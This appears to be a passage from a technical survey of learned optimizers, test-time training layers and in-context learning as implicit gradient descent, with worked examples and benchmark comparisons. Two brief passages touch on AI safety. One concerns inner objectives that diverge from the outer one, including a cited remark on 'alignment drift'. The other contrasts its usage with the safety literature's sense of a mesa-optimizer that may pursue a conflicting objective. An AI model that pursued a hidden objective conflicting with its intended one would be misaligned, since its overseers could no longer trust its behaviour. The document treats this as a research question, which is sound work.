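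*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports the largest extension in training length. Its optimizer was trained on tasks of 160 steps and then run for 250,000, more than 1,500 times as long. It stayed ahead of Adam on one very small language model and was about level with it on another. On a larger model, where it updated 85 million parameters, it matched Adam, but only when Adam updated the input and output layers. An optimizer trained on short runs can therefore still work on much longer ones, at least on models of this size.

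### What the trained rules compute

Success over longer runs would be easier to trust if researchers knew how the learned rules worked. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained optimizers on four small tasks and analyzed the best one for each. The optimizers received only the gradient as input and used a memory h to carry information from step to step.

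When the update is plotted against the gradient, with the memory held fixed, gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. For the learned optimizers, the curve was straight in the middle and levelled off at both ends, so an unusually large gradient could not cause an equally large update. Engineers add the same safeguard, called gradient clipping, to hand-designed optimizers. The learned clipping was stronger on tasks where large gradients were more common.

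To study the memory, they looked for its fixed points when the gradient is zero. All the optimizers settled near such points, and close to one the memory behaves like a set of separate running totals,

$$v_j \leftarrow \beta_j v_j + \alpha_j g + \text{constant},$$

where g is the gradient, β_j sets how slowly a total fades and α_j acts as its learning rate. This is the formula for momentum, with several fading speeds at once. In some optimizers the fading speed exactly matched the best hand-tuned value. The researchers also found learning-rate schedules and ways of adapting the learning rate to the problem.

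These findings suggest that meta-training mostly produced effective techniques that engineers already knew. On linear regression, the results also reflected the choice of meta-loss. The learned optimizer had a lower average loss because it made faster progress early on, but ordinary momentum kept lowering the loss late in the run. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) compared optimizers' updates without examining their internal workings. It found that the learned optimizers' updates were unlike those of Adam and plain gradient descent, but similar to those of Lion, a more recent optimizer.

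### Poor steps or a different target

A rule that optimizes badly and a rule that optimizes for something else can look the same at the end of a run. Suppose the inner loss is ½(θ − 1)² and both rules start from θ = 0. One takes gradient steps of size 0.001. The other takes steps of size 0.1 but adds a pull towards zero:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.1\big[(\theta-1) + 0.1\,\theta\big].$$

After about 2,400 steps, both rules are at 0.909. With more steps, the slow rule approaches 1, but the other stays at 0.909 because that is the minimizer of a different function, ½(θ − 1)² + 0.05θ².

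Nearly all the failures in this section look like poor optimization. Wu and colleagues' learning rates were too small, and VeLO became unstable or stalled on unfamiliar tasks. Metz and colleagues think the robot that stood still was stuck in a local minimum, since it was already standing still before training. None of these results points to a consistent alternative target, but a run that diverges or stalls early would not reveal one.

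*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) gives one clear example of a different target. It describes a learned optimizer whose meta-loss was the validation loss, meaning the loss on data that the inner model does not train on. The researchers ran it on the function ½(x − y)², which is zero everywhere on the line x = y. Adam went to the nearest point on the line and stopped. The learned optimizer also went to the line, but then moved along it to the origin, even though the gradient is zero on the line. It behaved as if the loss included a penalty on large weights.

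Designers often add such a penalty on purpose, because networks with smaller weights tend to do better on new data. Meta-training on validation loss probably led the optimizer to do the same. Metz and colleagues' earlier experiments support this explanation. They meta-trained one rule on training loss and another on validation loss. The first reduced the training loss quickly but did poorly on test data, while the second reached a lower test loss. Training loss and validation loss have different minimizers, so there was an objective gap from the start. The second rule reduced this gap by not simply minimizing the training loss.

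On ½(x − y)², however, small weights bring no benefit, but the optimizer still moved towards the origin because the preference for them had become part of its rule. The experiment examined only the finished optimizer, so it shows a mismatch but gives no evidence of drift. The paper mentions a suggestion that learned optimizers could become "a source of alignment drift" in the development of artificial general intelligence, but does not present this as an immediate danger.

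### A reinforcement learning rule with learned predictions

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving rewards. Designers usually decide what the agent should predict and write the rule that turns those predictions into better behaviour. The standard choice of prediction is a value, the total reward that the agent can expect from its current situation.

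In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh and colleagues left both choices to meta-training. Their system developed its own alternative to values and a form of bootstrapping, which uses later predictions to correct earlier ones. They meta-trained it only on toy environments, yet it achieved reasonable results on Atari games.

A larger version followed in *Nature* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025). *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* trained a separate network to produce targets for the agent's behaviour and internal predictions, and the agent learns by moving towards those targets. A summary of the work, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives the rule's average Atari score, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results, as 13.86, higher than earlier hand-designed rules achieved. The rule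 also worked on benchmarks not used in meta-training, including ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and the survival game Crafter.

The good transfer is little evidence of what the predictions mean. Researchers can compare an ordinary value prediction with the rewards that follow, as He and colleagues did with MuZero, because it has a definition. The learned predictions have no such definition. A prediction that rises before a reward could be estimating the reward's size, its timing, or something else that tends to come before it. Its meaning could also change from one game to another without affecting the score. The two-rule test above depends on knowing the true minimum of the inner loss, and nobody has written down an independent inner loss for these predictions.

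## Test-time training layers that work with the inner loss reversed

A test-time training layer takes gradient steps on an inner loss as the network reads its input. Its designers write this loss down in full, whereas the learned predictions at the end of the previous section have no stated meaning. Liu and colleagues found that networks with such layers do about as well when every inner step raises the loss instead of lowering it.

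### A small model inside the layer

In ordinary attention, a language model computes three vectors for each token, called its key, value and query. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and outputs an average of their values, weighted towards those whose keys most resemble the query. The model has to keep every key and value, so each new token takes more computation than the last.

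Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced the growing list of keys and values with a small model f of fixed size. Three learned matrices turn each token x into a key k = θ_K x, a value v = θ_V x and a query q = θ_Q x. The layer takes a gradient step that brings f(k) closer to v, then passes the query through the updated model to get its output z:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_W \|f(k_t;W_{t-1}) - v_t\|^2, \qquad z_t = f(q_t;W_t).$$

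W holds the weights of the inner model, which is either a single matrix or a two-layer network. These weights return to the same starting values for each new text, and the inner steps continue after training has ended, which gives the layer its name. All the other parameters, including the three matrices, train on the outer loss, which is next-token prediction for a language model. To save time, Sun and colleagues compute the gradients for 16 tokens at once, all from the same weights. (MesaNet solves its inner problem much more fully.)

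Most researchers describe the layer as a memory in which the inner steps store key-value pairs in W, and a query retrieves the value paired with the most similar key. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) presents this as a regression problem that the layer solves as it processes the text. Sun and colleagues found that, in a trained network, a single inner step reduced the inner loss on the current token, and that the improvement over the starting weights increased later in the text.

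However, training also shapes the inner loss, through θ_K and θ_V. Sun and colleagues describe this as selecting an inner task from a family of tasks. Some of these tasks are useless. If θ_V were zero, for example, every value would be zero, and an inner model that always output zero would minimize the inner loss. A low inner loss is therefore little evidence that a layer is doing something useful. Liu and colleagues changed the inner procedure to see what depended on it.

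### Changes that should have damaged a memory

They mostly studied LaCT, a design from *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025) that updates W once per large chunk of tokens and uses ordinary attention for nearby tokens. Their networks included a language model with 760 million parameters and a model that predicted what a scene looks like from a new viewpoint. They also tested ViTTT, an image classifier with a similar inner loop.

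In one experiment, Liu and colleagues increased only the number of inner steps in trained language and viewpoint networks. The inner loss fell, but both networks became steadily worse at their tasks. They consider this incompatible with the inner loop acting as a memory, because a memory should benefit from a better fit. The result is weaker evidence against a memory than it looks, because networks that had overfitted to the number of inner steps used in training would also get worse.

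The other experiments avoided this problem by training new networks. In one version, the inner steps used gradient ascent in both training and testing. In another, the layer used the key instead of the query to compute its output.

| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | New viewpoints, decibels (higher is better) | Image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
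| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys instead of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change did much harm, and both slightly improved the language model. With gradient ascent, the inner steps worsened the fit between keys and values, but the network's other weights had adapted to use the result.

The second change is easier to reconcile with a memory. A layer without separate queries can still retrieve something, because a token's key can match similar keys from earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues also plotted the queries and keys of a trained viewpoint network and found that they occupied different regions, so the inner model was receiving queries unlike the keys it had been fitted to. They argue that it therefore could not retrieve values reliably. But they did not make the same plot for ordinary attention, where queries and keys also come from separate matrices and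 could also differ.

### One inner step as linear attention

Liu and colleagues explain their results by rewriting the layer as linear attention, a simplified form of attention that multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query and adds up the results:

$$z = \sum_s v_s\,(k_s\cdot q) = \Big(\sum_s v_s k_s^\top\Big)q .$$

The matrix in brackets has a fixed size, so the network can add each new token's contribution to it and discard the key and value. Sun and colleagues had already proved that their layer gives exactly this output when the inner model is a single matrix that starts at zero, the step size is ½, and every gradient is computed at the starting weights. At those weights the inner model predicts zero, so the gradient for each token is −2vkᵀ, and a step of ½ adds vkᵀ to the matrix. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation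 Learning Lens* (2023) traces the connection between gradient descent and linear attention back to work from 1964.

Liu and colleagues extended the result to inner models with several layers, provided that the final layer is a plain matrix multiplication. Such a model has the form f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for all the earlier layers and W now denotes only the final matrix. Write g for the step size times the direction in which a change in the output f(k) lowers the inner loss fastest. By the chain rule, one inner step changes W to W + gφ(k)ᵀ. The output for a query is then

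$$z = W\varphi'(q) + g\,\big(\varphi(k)\cdot\varphi'(q)\big),$$

where φ′ is φ after its own parameters have taken the same step. The second term has the form of linear attention, with φ(k) as the key, φ′(q) as the query and g as the value. Further tokens add further terms of the same kind, and momentum only changes how much each one counts.

A scalar example shows why ascent can work. LaCT and ViTTT use the negative dot product −v·f(k) as their inner loss instead of the squared error. This loss is low when the output is large and points in the same direction as the value. Let the inner model be f(k) = wk, starting at w = 0, and let the key be 2, the value 3 and the step size 0.1. The inner loss is −6w, its gradient is −6, and one descent step takes w to 0.6. A query of 4 then gives an output of 2.4, the same as linear attention, which computes 0.1 × 3 × (2 × 4).

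Gradient ascent takes w to −0.6 instead and gives an output of −2.4. But if training also reverses the sign of θ_V, the value becomes −3 and the inner loss becomes 6w. Ascent then takes w to 0.6, and the output is 2.4 again. The two networks compute the same function, although the inner loss falls from 0 to −3.6 in one and rises from 0 to 3.6 in the other. The second network therefore doesn't work by lowering its inner loss, and there is no better reason to think that the first one does.

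The dot-product loss also has no minimum, so repeated descent steps increase w without limit, as with the linear energy −y in the section on learned energy functions. LaCT prevents this growth by rescaling its weights after each update, but extra steps on new tokens probably still overwrite more of what W stored before.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem requires a linear final layer with no bias term. LaCT and ViTTT meet this condition. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to other designs that meet it, such as Titans and Atlas, but did not test them. Sun and colleagues' own layers normalize the inner model's output, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.

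The name "linear attention" is also imprecise when φ changes. In ordinary linear attention, a token's key does not depend on the tokens the layer has already read. In the rewritten form, the key is φ(k), and every earlier token has altered φ. The output is therefore no longer a simple sum, and the network cannot compute it for all tokens in parallel.

To find out how much this matters, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the layer one after another and retrained the network each time. Updating only the final matrix, which keeps φ fixed, improved all three networks and lowered the language model's perplexity to 15.93. The last removal left standard linear attention, with a perplexity of 16.80 and a viewpoint score of 25.73 decibels. The paper's introduction reports that linear attention is worse by 0.87 in perplexity and 0.24 decibels, but this compares it with the best version, which updates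 only the final matrix. Compared with the original layer, linear attention is worse by 0.37 in perplexity and 0.21 decibels, and it made the image classifier slightly more accurate.

Differences this small are hard to interpret. If ascent and descent are mirror images, the 0.24 difference in their perplexities probably reflects chance variation between training runs. By that standard, switching to linear attention hurt the language model only slightly. Most of the drop in performance came from removing the last part, an operation that evens out the gradient's strength across directions. Before that removal, the simplified layer had a perplexity of 15.97, better than the original's 16.43.

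The gap was much larger in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Their 125-million-parameter language model had a perplexity of 15.23 with linear attention and 11.99 with nearly the full layer in the same surrounding network. The largest single improvement, from 14.05 to 12.35, came from letting later steps take account of earlier ones, by computing the gradients at updated weights every 16 tokens instead of computing all 2,048 at the starting weights. LaCT updates its weights far less often and has ordinary attention for nearby tokens, so its inner steps may have less to contribute.

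### Where the sign does matter

Hu (2026) proved in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* that, for the dot-product loss, the symmetry in the scalar example also holds for inner models with several layers. Any network that uses descent can be converted into one that uses ascent and produces the same outputs at every step, by flipping the signs of the final inner matrix's starting values and of the matrix that reads the layer's output. Training may not find this equivalent network, but because it exists, similar performance after retraining with ascent cannot show that the layer has no memory. Hu also noticed that the ascent option in ViTTT's code reverses only one of the two parts of its inner model.

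The symmetry fails for the squared error because that loss has a minimum. The table continues the scalar example with the squared-error loss ½(2w − 3)². In the ascent rows, the value is −3 instead of 3.

| Inner loss and direction | w after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, descent | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Dot product, ascent | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Squared error, descent | 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
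| Squared error, ascent | 0.6 | 1.44 | 2.62 |

The squared-error rows agree after the first step but not after later ones. Descent takes smaller steps as it approaches 1.5, where the key gives exactly the right value, while ascent takes larger and larger ones, and a change of sign cannot make up for this difference in step size.

Hu trained a small classifier with the squared-error loss to compare descent with ascent. For each problem, the classifier read 12 labelled examples from eight classes and then classified a new one. Across three training runs, accuracy averaged 79.47% with descent and 70.38% with ascent, both far better than guessing (12.5%). Both versions used the same settings, and ascent might have done better with settings chosen for it.

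Reversing the steps after training, when the network's other weights can no longer adapt, does much more damage. Hu did this to a released 760-million-parameter model of Sun and colleagues' design and measured its perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. Perplexity rose from 12.77 to 2,595.69 with the steps reversed, but only to 54.18 with the inner updates switched off.

Hu used the same model to test how much the network relies on correcting errors. With the plain squared error, the gradient is (Wk − v)kᵀ. The v part writes the new value, and the Wk part subtracts what the memory already returns for that key, so that the new value can replace the old one. Removing the Wk part raised perplexity only from 12.77 to 13.15. On this text, the network needed the inner updates but made little use of this correction. That might change on text that contradicts itself, where new information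 has to replace old, but Hu did not test this.

Sun and colleagues' code also differs from what its label suggests. It normalizes the inner model's prediction before comparing it with the target, so scaling the whole prediction has almost no effect on the loss. Hu showed that, as a result, the part of the gradient that comes from the prediction nearly cancels at the start of training. The term "squared error" in the code implies error correction, but the untrained layer does almost none of this kind. In three trained models, the prediction's part of the gradient was on average 25% to 32% as large as the whole gradient. Outer training had therefore introduced some error correction by changing the scaling factors inside the normalization. This is a rare observation of training changing an inner procedure, although it compares only the starting point with the finished networks.

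### Storing information without minimizing the loss

Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers work as linear attention instead of memorizing keys and values, but linear attention can itself be a memory. Suppose two keys, k₁ and k₂, have length one and are at right angles. After the layer has added v₁k₁ᵀ and v₂k₂ᵀ to its matrix, a query equal to k₁ returns exactly v₁. *Switching Linear Attention* also treats linear attention as one way of memorizing and retrieving. With gradient ascent, the same query returns −v₁, which contains the same information, and a later layer can reverse the sign.

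The ascent experiment is therefore strong evidence against the narrower claim that the layer works because its steps lower the inner loss. The loss is a convenient way to derive an update rule, but outer training can then use that rule for whatever helps the task, even if the loss doesn't describe it. Determining whether a particular network stores and retrieves information requires a separate test of retrieval.

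The usual test is to hide a passkey or a number in a long text and ask for it at the end. Results differ widely between designs. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that combined ordinary attention to the last 8,000 tokens with a test-time training layer. In texts of 32,000 tokens, a model with a key-value layer found the passkey 22% of the time, and a model without such a layer found it 26% of the time. The attention covers a quarter of the text, so the layer apparently retrieved nothing from the rest.

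By contrast, Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTT*, trained models whose ordinary attention covered only 512 tokens. One of them found the passkey in 88.8% of texts of the same length, so its test-time training layer must have carried the information. That layer was a version of LaCT that computed every gradient at the starting weights, ignoring everything it had already written. The usual version, which computes gradients at the current weights, found it in only 29.4%. Averaged over three kinds of hidden item and four text lengths, the first version scored 37.87% and the usual version 28.25%.

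The version with less of an optimizer inside was the better memory on average, but its whole advantage came from the passkey test. The usual version did better on the other two kinds of item. Li and colleagues suspected that inner models with several layers are too hard to fit in a single pass over the text. They tested this by fitting a single matrix and a two-layer network to the same keys and values. The matrix could reach a lower error after one pass, and the two-layer network did better than the matrix only after more passes.

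They then gave each layer of the inner model its own squared-error loss, so that each could correct its errors separately. With this change, the average rose to 50.47% and the language model's training loss fell. Better inner optimization helped here once a single pass could solve the inner problem.

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) gives another reason not to judge these layers by perplexity alone. Its design keeps separate learning rates, momentum and decay for each token, whereas LaCT averages the momentum over a whole chunk. It modelled language about as well as earlier designs but was better at retrieval, finding passkeys more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those in training, where earlier chunk-based designs failed. Liu and colleagues had found that removing momentum and separate learning rates slightly improved their language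 model's perplexity, but their measurements could not show whether it also made retrieval worse.

The inner loss can even stay low after a memory has lost what it stored. *Mem-TTT* (2026) adds a test-time training memory to models that control robots. One version learned to make four writes and was then run for 128 without a reset. In a direct test of recall, its error on the first four items rose from 11.4% to 111.2% of an empty memory's error on one benchmark and from 4.3% to 116.7% on another, so it ended up slightly worse than an empty memory. Yet the inner loss on those four pairs stayed at about a third of its value for an empty memory, which suggests that most of the information was still there. It stayed low because the background of the robot's images hardly changed, so the later writes kept that part accurate while they overwrote the rest.

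### Using the task loss as the inner loss

Tandon and colleagues removed the keys, the values and their separate loss. After reading each batch of 1,000 tokens, their network computes its ordinary next-token loss on that batch and takes a gradient step on some of its weights. Training adjusts the starting weights so that the network predicts well after these steps. In this end-to-end design, the inner and outer losses have the same formula, but the inner loss is computed on text the network has already read and the outer loss on the text that comes next.

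A matching formula does not by itself make the inner steps useful. Without these steps, a toy network with no attention could use only the current token to predict the next. Adding them barely helped if training had ignored them, but when training took them into account, the network did almost as well as one with full attention. Only the starting weights differed between the two cases; the steps and the objective were the same.

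Tandon and colleagues also converted a key-value network into an end-to-end one in stages, using models with 760 million parameters. The original network had a loss of 2.818, and a network with no inner updates had a loss of 2.827. They first replaced the query with the key and read the output before each update instead of after it, which raised the loss only to 2.819. This supports Liu and colleagues' finding that separate queries are unnecessary, but not their explanation. Liu and colleagues had argued that the key still plays two different roles because the inner model changes between writing and reading, but here it did not change between the two.

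Replacing the key-value loss with the next-token loss then lowered the network's loss to 2.806. The inner updates now improved on the network without them by 0.021, up from 0.008, so the choice of inner objective mattered. Liu and colleagues' analysis excludes this design, and their explanation of ascent does not apply to it, because it has no value matrix whose sign could change. A reversed step would directly make the text the network had just read less probable.

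A model with 3 billion parameters kept its advantage over full attention in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, however, it found a hidden passkey only 6% of the time, compared with 1% for the key-value design and 99% for full attention. Predicting ordinary text rarely requires recalling an exact string from many pages earlier, so an inner loss that rewards good prediction does little to make the network retain such strings.

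*GradMem* (2026) uses an inner loss closer to retrieval. It stores a text in a few memory vectors, using gradient steps to improve how well the whole model can reconstruct the text from them. The researchers compared it with LaCT and with Sun and colleagues' single-matrix layer on recalling values from their keys, in small four-layer models. With one step, GradMem did about as well as the single-matrix layer. With more steps, it had the best results overall, although its memory held only 1,024 numbers, versus about 17,000 for the single-matrix layer and 49,000 for LaCT.

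## Transformers that solve regression problems in context

GradMem and the test-time training layers take inner steps because their designers programmed them to. An ordinary transformer contains no such code, yet a trained one can learn a new task from a few examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. One explanation is that training has produced an optimizer inside the network that fits a small model to the examples. The evidence for this is strong in small networks trained on regression problems and much weaker in language models.

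### One attention layer as one gradient step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) gave small transformers N example pairs, each an input x_i with its label y_i, followed by a test input x whose label the network had to predict. One linear rule produced all the labels in a problem, and every problem had a new rule. The usual way to recover such a rule is to minimize the squared error

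$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \|Wx_i - y_i\|^2 .$$

One gradient step of size η, starting from a matrix W₀, changes the prediction for x by

$$\Delta W\,x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - W_0x_i)\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The right-hand side has the form of linear attention, with the inputs x_i as the keys, the test input as the query, and the remaining errors y_i − W₀x_i as the values. Each token holds both x_i and y_i, so one layer can compute the keys, query and values with fixed matrices.

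Suppose we have the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a test input of 3, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.4. The gradient is −5, so the step moves the weight to 2 and the prediction to 6. Linear attention gives the same prediction without computing a weight: 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6.

This construction shows only that suitable matrices exist. To see whether training finds them, the researchers trained one linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten input-output pairs. Its final loss equaled that of one gradient step with the best step size. After a rescaling that does not affect the output, its weights matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged.

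The trained layer and gradient descent also behaved alike outside the training conditions. Both got worse in the same way on larger inputs, because the step size suited only the original range. In the example, the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 6) follow the same rule, but a step of 0.4 moves the weight to 5.2 instead of 2. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, it quickly diverged, as did gradient descent with a step size tuned for a single step. With each update scaled to three-quarters of its size, both lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps. Step-count overfitting can therefore also occur in an optimizer that emerges from training without being designed.

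Transformers with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer, which evens out the curvature of the squared error. Early in training, the networks resembled plain gradient descent, and later they resembled the variant much more closely. The inner procedure changed during training, but its objective stayed the same, since both methods lower the same squared error.

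Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that no setting of one linear attention layer does better on such problems than the one that implements a single gradient step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, likewise found that the best solution is one gradient step, scaled differently in different directions. Training therefore found the best function that the layer could compute, which happens to be a gradient step. This is only weak evidence that training would favour an optimizer over some other good solution.

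### An inner objective for predicting sequences

Those networks were also trained only on regression, so they had to learn in context to do well. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) moved closer to language modelling in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* by training transformers to predict the next item in a sequence.

Each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest task, each item s_t was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. Other tasks hid part of the system's state or made its behaviour nonlinear. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so a network had to infer the matrix from the items so far instead of memorizing one.

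The researchers proposed that the network fits a matrix Φ, held in its activations, to the inner objective

$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac12\sum_{i<t}\|s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2 .$$

The first term measures how well Φ would have predicted the items already seen, and the second keeps Φ small. The minimizer predicts

$$\hat\Phi s_t = \Big(\sum_{i<t} s_{i+1}s_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i<t} s_is_i^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}s_t .$$

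Stacking one-step layers works poorly here because each token can use information only from earlier ones. The researchers instead showed that a series of linear attention layers can approximate the inverse matrix times s_t, improving the approximation at each layer. These layers make up most of the construction and prepare the problem for the last layer, which fits Φ with one gradient step to give the prediction.

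The evidence from the weights is clearest in simplified networks with linear attention. A single trained layer matched one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer network, researchers replaced each attention head's 3,200 parameters with 16, and the test loss barely changed. This shows the network had learned something highly regular, but the researchers could not map the compressed version exactly onto their algorithm.

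For larger networks they relied mostly on linear probes, simple decoders trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. After the first layer, a probe could recover the previous item from the current token, as it should if the network pairs each input with its target. When part of the state was hidden, the probe could recover several earlier items, as the theory also predicts. Probes in later layers recovered the next item and the inverse-matrix product more accurately. As sequences grew longer, a standard seven-layer transformer also improved at almost the same rate as seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings for accuracy, not to match the transformer.

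Some of this evidence also fits other explanations. Regularized least squares is close to the best possible predictor for the simplest sequences, so any network that predicts them well will give similar outputs. A probe for the next item should succeed in any network whose predictions improve from layer to layer. The probe for the inverse-matrix product is stronger evidence, because that product has little obvious use outside the proposed algorithm. It shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. Reversing the inner objective would be a stronger test, but this is hard to do when the objective isn't written in the code.

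The researchers got more direct evidence by changing the task and giving the trained networks ordinary regression problems, written as a sequence of alternating inputs and labels. The predictions improved with more examples but stayed worse than those of proper regression. The network paired every item with the next one, so it learned to predict each label from its input and also the next input from each label, although a label and the next input were unrelated.

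With the rule y = 2x, for example, the inputs 1 and −1 give the sequence 1, 2, −1, −2. The correct pairs, 1 → 2 and −1 → −2, give a slope of 2. Adding the false pair 2 → −1 lowers the least-squares slope to one third. Ordinary least squares with the same false pairs had an error curve similar to the network's, including a brief rise in error after the first few examples. Placing a trained separator token between the examples greatly improved the results.

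This is an objective gap that appears only on the new task. Minimizing L_t gives good predictions on the training sequences because every neighbouring pair is informative. On regression problems, the minimizer itself is wrong, so a better optimizer would not correct the predictions.

Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer because the network acquired it through training. Their use of the term is narrower than in the safety literature, where Hubinger and colleagues had in mind systems that search over outputs, plans or strategies, possibly for an objective that conflicts with the base objective. The procedure here adjusts only the coefficients of a linear model, and its objective is close to the outer objective applied to past items. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the result as a toy model and say that more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

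### Whether language models do the same

Language models learn from ordinary text, most of which is not made up of labelled examples. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen et al., 2023) found that in-context learning in pretrained language models does not match gradient descent.

*Learning without training* (2025) calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis but also describes a rival, that the examples mainly help a model retrieve abilities it already has. It supports the rival with a 2022 finding that giving the examples random labels does not dramatically reduce performance. Fitting a regression to random labels would make its predictions inaccurate. In the example with a test input of 3, changing the labels from 2 and 4 to 4 and −1 changes the prediction from 6 to 1.2. A language model that performs nearly as well with random labels is probably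 not learning the task from those labels. It could still learn from examples when a task is unfamiliar, so each hypothesis may be right for different tasks.

The procedure may also depend on the training data and on when training stops. *Learning without training* cites evidence that real in-context learning emerges only when the training data are diverse enough, and von Oswald and colleagues mention work in which it disappeared after long training.

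Recent work has not settled whether gradient descent explains in-context learning. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product between examples with another measure of similarity. This would extend the theory to the softmax attention that most language models use. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) questions whether plain self-attention is suited to in-context learning on general tasks. *Context Collapse* (2026) still presents the gradient-descent account as a theoretical result about regression. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues, lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to fit into a single theory.

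### Building the inferred algorithm into a layer

If a transformer needs several layers to approximate least squares, a network with a layer that solves the problem exactly should do as well with fewer layers. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer in 2023, partly to test their hypothesis. On their synthetic sequences, a two-layer network containing it predicted better than standard seven-layer transformers.

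The original layer was impractical for language. It had to process tokens one after another, which made training about ten times slower at 400 million parameters, and it could not be trained to forget old tokens, which raised perplexity by about 23%. *MesaNet* introduced a version that solves both problems. For each token, it minimizes

$$\tfrac12\sum_i \zeta_i\,\|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2 + \tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top),$$

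where k_i and v_i are the keys and values of the tokens so far. The weights ζ_i shrink as tokens get older, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of learned penalties. The minimizer applied to a query q gives

$$G(H+\Lambda)^{-1}q, \qquad G=\sum_i\zeta_i v_ik_i^\top,\quad H=\sum_i\zeta_i k_ik_i^\top .$$

Linear attention would return only Gq. The inverse matrix corrects for keys that overlap or repeat. Suppose a token with key 1 and value 3 appears ten times, and no forgetting is applied. For a query of 1, linear attention adds up the copies and returns 30. With Λ = 1, the new layer returns 30/11, or about 2.7, which is close to the stored value of 3.

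Repeated tokens can still make the layer unstable when it forgets very little. This happened with long runs of blank tokens in some training texts, especially those containing code, so the researchers set a minimum amount of forgetting.

The layer avoids computing the inverse by solving (H + Λ)q\* = q with the conjugate gradient method, and then returns Gq\*. Each step moves q\* in a direction that does not undo the progress of earlier steps. With no steps, q\* equals q and the layer becomes linear attention. The number of steps controls how exactly the layer solves its inner problem.

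The networks trained with 30 steps per token. Using fewer steps after training made predictions worse, mostly late in the text, where some of the inner problems are harder. Stopping each solve at a set precision instead matched the results of 30 steps with about nine on average. Like implicit differentiation, the backward pass assumes an accurate solution, so training does not push the network to compensate for an unfinished one. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that a lower inner loss hurt the task in networks trained with an inner procedure that stopped far short of a solution.

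### Where an exact solution helps

The researchers compared different layers inside the same surrounding network and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The table shows perplexity averaged over six text collections, after training on 50 billion tokens. Gated linear attention takes no solver steps. Gated DeltaNet takes one gradient step per token on the squared error of the newest pair. Like MesaNet, both can forget old tokens.

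| Parameters | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 million | 20.62 | 20.35 | 20.34 | 19.89 |
| 400 million | 16.05 | 15.79 | 15.67 | 15.66 |
| 1 billion | 14.03 | 13.87 | 13.79 | 13.79 |

Perplexity falls at every size as the layer solves its inner problem more fully, so better inner optimization seems to improve the outer loss. Most of the gain comes from the single error-correcting step, and solving the whole problem lowers perplexity by at most another 0.12. The solver may not account for all of that further drop, because MesaNet also stores two matrices per attention head instead of one and fits all earlier tokens, not just the newest.

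MesaNet matched the transformer's average at the two larger sizes, but in a different way. It predicted better early in a text, with an advantage that lasted beyond 512 tokens, and worse later on. Its results on other tasks were also uneven:

- When a test asked for facts stated earlier in the text, the largest MesaNet averaged 41.8%. This was the best result for any layer with a fixed-size memory, but the transformer reached 52.3%.
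- On one of these recall tests, where the answers usually appear near the start of a long document, plain DeltaNet beat MesaNet by 38.3% to 32.7%.
- On translation from 50 examples, the 400-million-parameter MesaNet scored 3.8 BLEU and the transformer 5.9.
- When unscrambling words from 100 examples, the largest MesaNet got 10.1% right, compared with 7.0% for the transformer.
- On common-sense questions that need little context, the largest MesaNet scored 50.5%, slightly below the other layers with fixed-size memories. Attention to only the last four tokens scored 49.6%, so these questions reveal little about the inner solver.

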